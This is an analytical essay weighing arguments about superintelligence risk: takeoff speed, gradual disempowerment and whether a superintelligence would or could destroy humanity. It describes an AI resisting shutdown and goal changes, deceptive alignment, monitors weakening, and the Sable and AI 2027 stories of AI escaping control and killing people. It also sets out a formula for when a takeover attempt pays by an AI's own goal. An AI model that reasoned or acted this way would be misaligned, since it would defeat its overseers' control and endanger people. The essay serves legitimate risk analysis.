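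This answers the worry that early rules would be the wrong ones, since a testing office is useful under many different rules. But Winter and Bullock assume that AI could bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within about ten years. Someone who shares Ng's view that the danger is centuries away would have little reason to fund the office now.

Most people who expect a late arrival have a much shorter wait in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date, so the AI Futures Project guesses one from their comparison, since roughly 50 to 100 years separated industrialisation from electrification. It argues that even a wait that long would only pass the problem on to today's children. It also lists four problems that people now wish earlier generations had tackled:

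- A large move to nuclear power could do much to limit climate change, but would now take decades.
- The American federal debt has reached $36 trillion.
- Some bacteria resist almost all antibiotics, because doctors prescribed the drugs too freely.
- Homes in big cities have become too expensive for most people, because nobody built enough of them.

All four are real cases of harmful delay, but the list is selective. People don't regret ignoring problems that went away by themselves, so a list of regrets can't show how often early action is worth the effort. People also knew decades ago how to build more houses or prescribe fewer antibiotics, whereas no one yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe. That could mean early work would achieve little, as Ng thought, or that preparation will take unusually long and should begin sooner.

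The nuclear example supports both sides. Russell notes that the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely restricted the growth of nuclear power. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added new capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. He concludes that people who neglect a technology's risks lose its benefits too. But if nuclear power could have done much to limit climate change, the reaction to the accidents made climate change worse. Early action against the dangers of AI could likewise make other dangers worse.

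### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor give a more careful reason not to base policy on superintelligence now. They call a risk *speculative* if nobody knows whether it is zero but further research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a path that would either hit or miss, so the 2 per cent described only the astronomers' uncertainty, which further measurements removed.

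Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear war is different. A 10 per cent chance of war in the next decade reflects decisions that leaders have not made yet, so more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes a disaster by pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. It depends on assumptions about AI that may turn out to be false.

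They also object to assigning probabilities to the danger and using them in a cost-benefit calculation. A car insurer can estimate the chance of a crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game. There are no similar past events or precise models for an AI catastrophe, so the probabilities people give are personal judgements, which often differ by a factor of ten or more.

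The AI Futures Project replies that the risk of nuclear war is no easier to estimate. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter at 40 per cent or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Someone who knew the whole future would give nuclear war and AI catastrophe each a chance of either 0 or 100 per cent. The AI Futures Project also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor take seriously the possibility that AI will erode social trust, although nobody has a precise model of that either.

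So the difference is one of degree, but it still matters, because early research is especially valuable when it can settle whether a danger is real. Suppose an asteroid has a 2 per cent chance of hitting a city and doing $100 billion of damage, and a reliable defence costs $1 billion.

- Doing nothing has an expected cost of 2 per cent of $100 billion, which is $2 billion.
- Building the defence at once costs $1 billion.
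- Spending $100 million on telescopes first, and building the defence only if the asteroid is on course to hit, has an expected cost of $100 million plus 2 per cent of $1 billion, or $120 million.

Starting with research is by far the cheapest choice, as long as it leaves enough time to build the defence. If a risk is speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, that is a reason to study it early rather than start with the most expensive response.

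Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with this. They make reducing uncertainty a leading goal of AI policy, so the AI Futures Project is a little unfair when it interprets them as wanting policymakers to set such risks aside. They oppose drastic action taken before the evidence is in. They returned to this objection in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* According to a summary by the blogger Stephen Downes, they object that extraordinary measures restrict people because of harms that have not happened, burden people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government processes.

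Alexander uses COVID-19 as an example of what can go wrong while people wait for evidence. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new virus. "Growthers" saw that cases were multiplying and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that most alarming predictions fail, and that this one depended on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as easily outside China as inside it. The growthers were right, and the countries that waited for proof lost time they needed.

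Alexander anticipates the complaint that he picked a scare that came true. He mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded, and says he asks only that people not treat deep uncertainty as proof of safety. That is reasonable, but the growthers had a virus that doctors could identify and cases that they could count. Superintelligence has no equivalent, so the evidence for alarm is less direct, and the pandemic can't show how likely an AI catastrophe is.

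The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, offers a rule for deciding when a risk is too unlikely to bother with. The worse the possible outcome, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In a simple version, a precaution is worth taking if

chance of disaster × damage > cost of the precaution,

assuming that the precaution would prevent the disaster. A $1 million precaution against $100 million of damage is worthwhile if the chance is above 1 per cent. Against $100 billion of damage, it is worthwhile if the chance is above 1 in 100,000.

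Price also responds to the complaint that AI probabilities lack a foundation. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. There had been too few flights to settle the matter. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers' rough judgement proved much closer. Price argues that decision-makers have to use such judgements whenever doing nothing is one of the choices.

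Anyone could abuse the rule to demand almost any sacrifice by describing a terrible enough outcome, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt those probabilities, so this reply won't persuade them. The Challenger engineers also knew a great deal about a machine they had designed, while nobody has designed a superintelligence.

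Price borrows another comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The emergency-room standard makes sense for AI safety research and monitoring, because a false alarm only wastes some money. The courtroom standard is easier to justify when a government wants to ban research or restrict what people may do with AI. Someone can therefore consistently support urgent research on superintelligence while opposing urgent restrictions.

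### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Ng thought alarm about AI did harm as well as wasting time. In Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he complained that people were using hype about evil AI to cover up the more serious problem of job losses. Many critics have since made similar complaints. A 2023 editorial in Nature called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already doing harm.

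Swoboda and colleagues turned this complaint into a formal argument. Its main premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the other is that these effects distract people from the harms AI is already causing. The table gives their main reply on each effect.

| Claimed effect | Reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better |
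| Technology executives dominate policy debates | Executives have long done so in other industries, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did |
| AI companies steer discussion towards future risks | Companies also react to present harms: Google took its Gemini image generator offline after it produced biased and historically false pictures |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks |

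Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that there can be trade-offs. For example, removing biased and offensive material from a model's training data might help people now but do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

The paper shows more convincingly that the critics lack evidence than that they are wrong. ChatGPT may explain most of the investment boom, but talk of all-powerful AI could still have added to it. Most of the paper's examples also date from 2023 and 2024. One of its authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023 and so has taken a side in the dispute.

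Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity's survival. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Depending on the experiment, all participants then judged whether AI could cause various effects, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter.

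The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But the headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than a catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. The second experiment gave some sign of distraction, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

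This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about present harms, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can rate both extinction and job losses as serious, but a parliament has limited time for debate, and a research funder can't give the same money to two projects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction and notes that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

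The available figures don't suggest that institutions give present harms less attention than catastrophic risks. In 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that papers on problems such as bias and fairness outnumbered papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences, and said that no law aimed at catastrophic misalignment had passed. The project has an interest in showing that its cause is short of resources. The ratio also can't show how much more work on bias there would have been without talk of extinction.

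Talk of extinction may fail to win public support even if it isn't distracting. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that it has not led to sustained public pressure for better AI policy, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to picture how the danger would affect them. After testing messages on 1,063 people, the researchers recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. This recommendation is about persuading the public, and a risk can be urgent even if most people prefer not to hear about it.

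Some measures address both current harms and the risks of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project all support protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report serious incidents. The same reporting rule could cover a hiring tool that rejects women and an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment. An agency with twenty engineers would still have to decide which of the two to investigate first.

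## Whether a gradual transition would be safer

Some people accept that superintelligence may arrive within a few decades but don't worry much, because they expect it to develop gradually. They are counting on a slow takeoff, which is different from a late one. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* treats the date and the speed as separate questions. Human-level AI might arrive in 2029 and take twenty years to develop into superintelligence, or it might arrive in 2070 and do so within months. The later date would give people forty more years to prepare, but almost no time to react once human-level AI arrived. It could also make a fast takeoff more likely, because the world would have far more computers to run a newly discovered method.

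### What counts as slow

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A fast one (minutes to days) would be over before a parliament could meet, while a moderate one (months or years) would leave time to pass an emergency law, and a slow one (decades or centuries) to train a new generation of specialists. But AI Impacts points out that people may not agree on when a takeoff has begun or ended.

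Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition based on economic output instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the usual rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history.

A gradual transition would also change the world earlier than a fast one. In two hypothetical worlds, output first starts doubling every year in 2040. In one, growth stays at 3 per cent until then. In the other, it rises to 19 per cent in 2036, so by 2040 the economy is about 78 per cent larger than in the first. The reason to expect the second world is that weaker versions of a technology usually come first and are already useful. For example, a company would rent an AI that could do most of an engineer's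 job rather than wait for one that could do all of it.

The essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that "slow" is misleading because a "slow" takeoff may bring powerful AI sooner. It suggests the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead. History favours a smooth takeoff. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found only two probable cases, both before 3000 BC. However, nobody has good figures for output that long ago, and no machines could do research in the past.

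*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that smooth technical progress may not show up in economic statistics until very late. In the table, which uses illustrative numbers, the AI-driven part of the economy grows tenfold every year while the rest grows by 3 per cent.

| Year | AI's share of the economy | Growth of the whole economy that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
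| 3 | 22% | 28% |
| 4 | 73% | 196% |

AI grows at the same rate throughout, but a finance minister watching only total growth would see little unusual until the third year. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. People who want an early warning therefore have to track AI's capabilities as well as its effect on GDP.

### Learning from small failures

The main argument that a gradual transition would be safer is that weak systems would fail first, and people would find and fix the cause before anyone built something more powerful. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations already adopt technology gradually, because they don't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws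 or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

Institutions do sometimes learn like this. After the flash crash of 2010, new rules introduced circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. More recently, in a test of hacking skills run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October AISI had restricted internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designed them. It could then resume most of the work.

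AISI responded quickly and sensibly, but it had no customers to lose by pausing. An AI company that pauses for two months may fall behind a rival that keeps working.

Small failures also teach people little about systems that behave well only while someone is watching. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a system. Eighty are reliable, 15 misbehave openly, and five would misbehave only if they could avoid being caught. The tests remove the 15, which cuts the share of bad versions from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. But the tests can't detect any of the bad versions that remain, and the developer now has a long record of successful tests as a reason to give the remaining versions more power.

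Researchers call this problem deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deceptive behaviour, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers have an advantage over a model because they can examine its internal workings, and better AI also helps them detect deception. Whether this is enough depends on whether detection improves as quickly as the models do.

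### Points at which to step in

Even if some dangers escape the tests, people might have many chances to stop before a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument and trace it to several well-known sceptics. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and so would want to preserve them, much as people need the plants that produce oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, which is a long way off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then Alphabet's chairman, asked whether people wouldn't simply notice the danger and turn the computers off. (He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through misuse.)

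Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks into one argument that people can prevent a catastrophe because they have five opportunities to intervene. People can decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons, and whether to shut it down.

According to the paper, the last four checkpoints offer little protection once a superintelligence exists. The system could earn money by trading, break into weapons systems, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This argument assumes that the system already has all of these skills. In a slow takeoff, people would spend years with systems that had only some of them, such as one that traded brilliantly but couldn't yet hide copies of itself. Shutting down a system at that stage could work, so gradual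 progress makes the later checkpoints more useful.

People would still have to recognise the danger and agree to act. Swoboda and colleagues point out that developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do and understand little of how it works. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no leading laboratory joined. This shows that companies may not use a chance to stop, although they might react differently to a disaster than to an open letter.

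One of the checkpoints, whether to have a fully automated economy, may pass without a collective decision. Millions of employers will each decide whether to replace a few more people, and the extent of automation will depend on those combined choices rather than on a vote.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build *resilience*, a society's capacity to deal with harm, whatever its source. This approach doesn't rely on finding the right moment to stop. They group the measures into four kinds.

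| Kind of measure | Examples | Effect if superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Helpful |
| Building the capacity to respond | Technical experts in government, research on risks | Helpful |
| Specific safeguards | Early warning systems, duties to report incidents | Helpful |
| Spreading AI widely | Freely downloadable models, competition, several regulators | Could make it harder to control |

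The alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on downloadable models. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread. They also think it would make society more fragile. If nearly every business relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

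In their May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for hard-to-make materials such as enriched uranium, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI. Resilience would instead make the later steps of an attack harder. Someone who gets instructions for a virus from a chatbot still needs the materials, so governments could require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. This check works wherever the instructions came from. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson's 2026 paper for the think tank RAND, also calls for resilience to be at the core of national AI strategy.

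The May essay concedes that attackers don't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI, so the delays that protect jobs don't protect against misuse. It also concedes that the American government's work on resilience so far has been "underwhelming". A gradual transition gives governments time to build defences, but this government has made little use of that time.

The fourth kind of measure is also hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model, no government can take it back. Someone who gives superintelligence even a modest chance should therefore support the first three kinds much more readily than the fourth.

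### Steady progress and short leads

Resilience takes years to build, and even a gradual transition may not allow enough time. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson expects about three years to pass between AI that can do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He expects clearly superhuman AI to follow within another year. By comparison, the European Union needed more than three years just to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law, and during that time the release of ChatGPT forced legislators to rethink part of it.

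The AI Futures Project makes the same point about its own forecasts, which contain no sudden jumps. It compares progress to the side of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the next, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it." Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that Davidson's figure of three years leaves out delays in adoption. Those delays are a good reason to expect a longer transition, but only if they persist once AI can learn a job as a new employee does.

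Another hope is that gradual progress would keep any one company or country from getting too far ahead. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that it might not. He thought that, historically, a state about 30 years ahead in technology could have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. If AI made progress ten times faster, a three-year lead would be equivalent to that 30-year lead. At a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough.

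Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A lead measured in time shrinks as general progress speeds up. Suppose the leading laboratory is 30 ideas ahead and its rival finds ten ideas a year, which makes the lead three years. Then progress speeds up to 100 ideas a year, but most of the new ideas are public, so both laboratories get them. The leader might now be 40 ideas ahead, but its rival can catch up in less than five months. The leader would need to be 300 ideas ahead to keep its three-year lead.

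The correction makes a decisive lead less likely as long as most discoveries become public. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that publicly available AI was at most a few months behind the best AI. But a laboratory whose own AI made most of its discoveries could keep them secret, and the original argument would then regain much of its force.

The people who fear a fast takeoff would like a slower one too. Kokotajlo and many co-authors have published "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence that he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. Under the plan, the United States and China would make their AI research highly transparent to each other so that neither feels forced to race. "AI 2040" argues that governments will have to create the extra time through policy, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to provide it.

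### Losing influence without a takeover

A slow, peaceful transition could also be disastrous. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. People influence these systems openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because these systems can't function without their labour. If AI replaced that labour, the second kind of influence would disappear and the first would weaken.

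In one scenario, an accounting firm replaces half its staff with AI because a rival has done so and cut its prices. Students stop training as accountants, so the next firm finds fewer people to hire even if it prefers them to AI. The same happens in law, logistics and management. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, but in this scenario a growing share of that money goes to whoever owns the AI.

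This changes which taxes the government depends on. In the table's invented example, AI triples the country's output while total wages fall by half. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and other income at 20 per cent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Other income | 40 | 270 |
| Tax revenue from wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax revenue from other income | 8 | 54 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 69% | 14% |

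The government has more than twice as much money as before and could easily support everyone who has lost a job. But it used to depend on healthy, educated workers for its revenue, and now it depends mostly on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive to their citizens.

The government then automates its own work. It replaces police officers and officials who might have refused an unjust order with systems that carry it out, and better surveillance lets the government stop protests before they grow. Elections continue, but politicians depend on AI to write laws that few people can understand. AI companies use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

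At this stage people may be richer than they are today, but they can no longer steer their society. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. It becomes *absolute* if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy and the government has no reason to raise people's benefits to match, so that they can't afford food even though the economy is booming. The risk analysis *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar chain, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to meet their basic needs.

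Every AI system on this path could do exactly what its owner asked, so aligning each one would not be enough. A reliable off switch would not be enough either, because no single system would be causing the problem.

The path has weak points, though. People could own shares in the AI companies, directly or through a public fund. Revenue that doesn't come from workers needn't destroy democracy either, as Norway's oil shows, although Norway was a democracy long before it found oil. If AI can't take over some essential work, the people who do it keep their power to strike.

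Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios every feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In real history, people losing money and status form movements, win elections and sometimes start revolutions. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that attempts to protect people can backfire. If voters demand that the state support everyone AI has replaced, they become dependent on the state just as it stops depending on them.

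Jedlička is probably right that people would resist. But resistance works best while employers and governments still need workers, so a long, comfortable transition could be dangerous if people waited until its end to object. Jedlička doesn't claim that conflict would guarantee safety, and thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the technology arrives.

Kasirzadeh's slower route to catastrophe ends in collapse, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights have built up. In Kulveit's account, by contrast, the economy may keep running well but serve something other than people. Narayanan and Kapoor take accumulating harms more seriously than a robot takeover, especially inequality and the concentration of power, but they doubt that such harms would threaten humanity's existence. Kulveit's path requires AI to replace almost all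 human work, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect in the foreseeable future.

### Which catastrophes researchers expect

Many AI safety researchers were worried about more than a sudden takeover even before language models became famous. In August 2020, the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* went to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of these causes was:

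- a single hostile AI system that quickly becomes able to dominate the world;
- several AI systems that learn in training to seek influence, and later take it from people;
- AI systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about;
- a war that AI helped to bring about or make worse;
- deliberate misuse.

The median answers for these five ranged only from 10 to 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. For the sudden takeover by a single system, the middle half of answers ranged from 5 to 20 per cent. Since entering the field, 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for that scenario, possibly because they had come to expect another catastrophe first. The first three scenarios, which all involve AI with the wrong goals, together had a median of 50 per cent.

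So showing that a sudden takeover is impossible would have removed only a modest part of these researchers' concern. The survey can't show how likely a catastrophe is, because respondents had to assume one. It is also six years old, and respondents had little confidence in their answers (a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6). They had chosen to work on AI risk, so they don't represent AI researchers in general.

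### Whether people are using the time

If gradual progress makes AI safer, oversight should improve as AI does. AISI has been measuring one part of this in its pre-release tests of advanced models. Companies often use a second AI model to monitor an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and block anything harmful. In May 2026, AISI warned that such oversight was likely to get harder unless people intervened.

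In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". For example, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

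AISI could give the warning and then check it only because AI was improving gradually enough to measure, which supports the hopeful view. But oversight still got harder after the warning, so the time has not yet produced the improvement that view needs. Little more than half a year passed between the two reports, which is not long for developing new methods. On Davidson's forecast, however, people would have only five or six such periods between AI that can do a fifth of all work and AI that can do all of it.

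## Whether superintelligence could and would destroy humanity

Weaker oversight is dangerous only if a powerful AI would do serious harm without it. Some experts doubt that it would, even though they accept that very powerful machines may be built. Some of them think a machine would have no motive to harm people. Others think it would have no means of killing everyone, or that people could restrain it whatever it wanted. If any one of these three views is right, a superintelligence won't deliberately wipe out humanity, so anyone who expects that outcome has to rebut all three.

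### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he expected superhuman systems to arrive soon and be able to hack anything and "acquire real power and resources".

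Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Coxon gave no probability in his statement. Maxwell reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low but worries about later ones that could improve themselves. Hubinger added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, responded to the two men's comments by calling for a treaty on superintelligent AI.

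Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, answered Coxon two days later in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026). Cooper is a television presenter who had interviewed Coxon. Marcus's title refers to 2030, but Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over the ten years, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 4 per cent. It would probably be lower, because Hubinger is worried about systems that don't exist yet. Someone could therefore accept Hubinger's estimate and still think Marcus is very likely to be right about 2030.

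Other critics objected to the figure itself. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, makes the same complaint as Narayanan and Kapoor, that such estimates have no foundation. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, but Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Hubinger's figure is evidence that a well-informed person is seriously worried, but the reasons behind it matter more than the number because it isn't a measurement.

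### Whether a machine would have a motive

On 20 September, Scott Alexander, who has estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity as between one in five and one in three, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he called most scenarios in which AI destroys humanity "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligence told to make paperclips uses everything within reach as raw material, including people.

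In his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. Humans often want to dominate their rivals because evolution favored ancestors who did, but nobody has to give a machine that desire. Yann LeCun has also long argued that a machine would have no drive to dominate or survive unless someone built one in.

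Readers on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, object that Pinker is attacking a claim that few people make. In a discussion there, *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, they quote him mocking the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", and complain that he ignores instrumental convergence. This is the name for the step in the classic case for concern where almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running and to gather resources. ("Wanting" something here means reliably acting to bring it about, with or without feelings.)

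Suppose a library tells an AI agent to translate all its books into Welsh, a job that will take ten years. If someone switches the agent off in the third year, most of the books will stay untranslated, so the agent has a reason to prevent the shutdown. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would let it translate faster, and to stop engineers from changing its goal. An agent with an unrelated goal, such as mapping the seabed, would have reason to do the same things.

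Pinker's point that intelligence doesn't supply goals is also a premise of the argument. Intelligence doesn't supply kindness any more than it supplies a desire for power, so a superintelligence could be very good at pursuing something that has no value to people. Bostrom calls this independence of intelligence and goals the *orthogonality thesis*.

Pinker also doubts that a machine could be clever enough to take over the world but foolish enough to misunderstand a request for paperclips. His argument counts against scenarios in which the machine misunderstands its instructions, but not against those in which it understands them perfectly and acts on some other goal it picked up in training, much as a student who cheats in an exam usually knows what the teacher wanted.

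It is less certain how widely instrumental convergence applies. People sometimes support it by counting outcomes, on the assumption that a machine is equally likely to favour any of them. If a machine could bring about ten futures and had to stay switched on for nine of them, there would then be a 90 per cent chance that it would want to stay on. But developers don't choose a machine's goals at random. They can train it to accept being switched off, and the count doesn't show how often that training will fail.

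Having a reason to seize control is also different from having a good enough reason. If the machine gets nothing when an attempt fails, then by the standard of its own goal an attempt is worthwhile only if

chance of success > value of cooperating ÷ value of having control.

Suppose the translating agent has a 98 per cent chance of finishing the job if it cooperates with people, and would be certain to finish if it controlled the world. It should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 98 per cent. But suppose another agent wants to make as much money as possible, and could make $1 billion by cooperating or $1 trillion by taking control. For that agent, any chance of success above 0.1 per cent is enough.

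So the danger depends a great deal on whether the machine's goal is limited or open-ended. Even a limited goal protects people only as long as the machine doubts it would win. A superintelligence that was 99 per cent sure of success would take over just to finish a translation, unless it also cared about what people wanted. Whether a superintelligence would take over therefore depends partly on whether it could, and the cooperation of weaker systems can't settle how a much stronger one would behave.

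Conflicting goals don't have to end in destruction either. Countries compete for water, land and trade, but they usually don't try to exterminate one another, because fighting harms both sides and both can gain from a deal. This objection is good as long as people have something to offer or some way to fight back, but it is much weaker for a machine that no longer needs them. People have driven many animals to extinction without hating them, often by turning their habitat into farmland.

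Another objection is that today's models don't pursue a single goal tirelessly. They learn from human writing and pick up a mix of human habits, including politeness and a tendency to give up. An AI like that might never carry out a ten-year plan against its makers. But companies are training models to work longer without supervision because customers want agents that finish the job, and this training makes the models more like the single-minded agent in the argument.

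A machine's motive could also come from a person. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), the journalist Carl Franzen is less afraid of AI choosing to kill humanity than of people using it to oppress and kill one another. LeCun and Pinker's argument does not rule this out. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would be extremely dangerous if it served someone who wanted to rule the world, although most tyrants would want to keep some people alive to rule.

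### Whether it could kill everyone

Marcus doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over the world, but his main argument does not depend on this. Even if machines were hostile and superintelligent and nobody could unplug them, he argues, someone would still have to explain how this would lead to the death of every human being. He says he has never seen anyone do so "with nuance and sophistication".

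The best attempt he knows of is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises the book's claim that the big AI companies are working towards machines that surpass people in every field, and that success would end life on Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it behaves well in training, rather than writing goals into it. The resulting goals may match the developers' intentions only in conditions like those of training. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sweet, energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners with almost no energy. A superintelligence with goals that differed from its developers' intentions would, they argue, have little use for humans and could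 put the Earth's matter and energy to other purposes.

The book illustrates this with a story about an AI called Sable. It secretly escapes its company's control, gathers money and human helpers, and causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI. Its industry then grows until it leaves no room for people. *AI 2027* has a similar ending, which Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* A superintelligence waits until people trust it and the world is rich and peaceful. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the rest.

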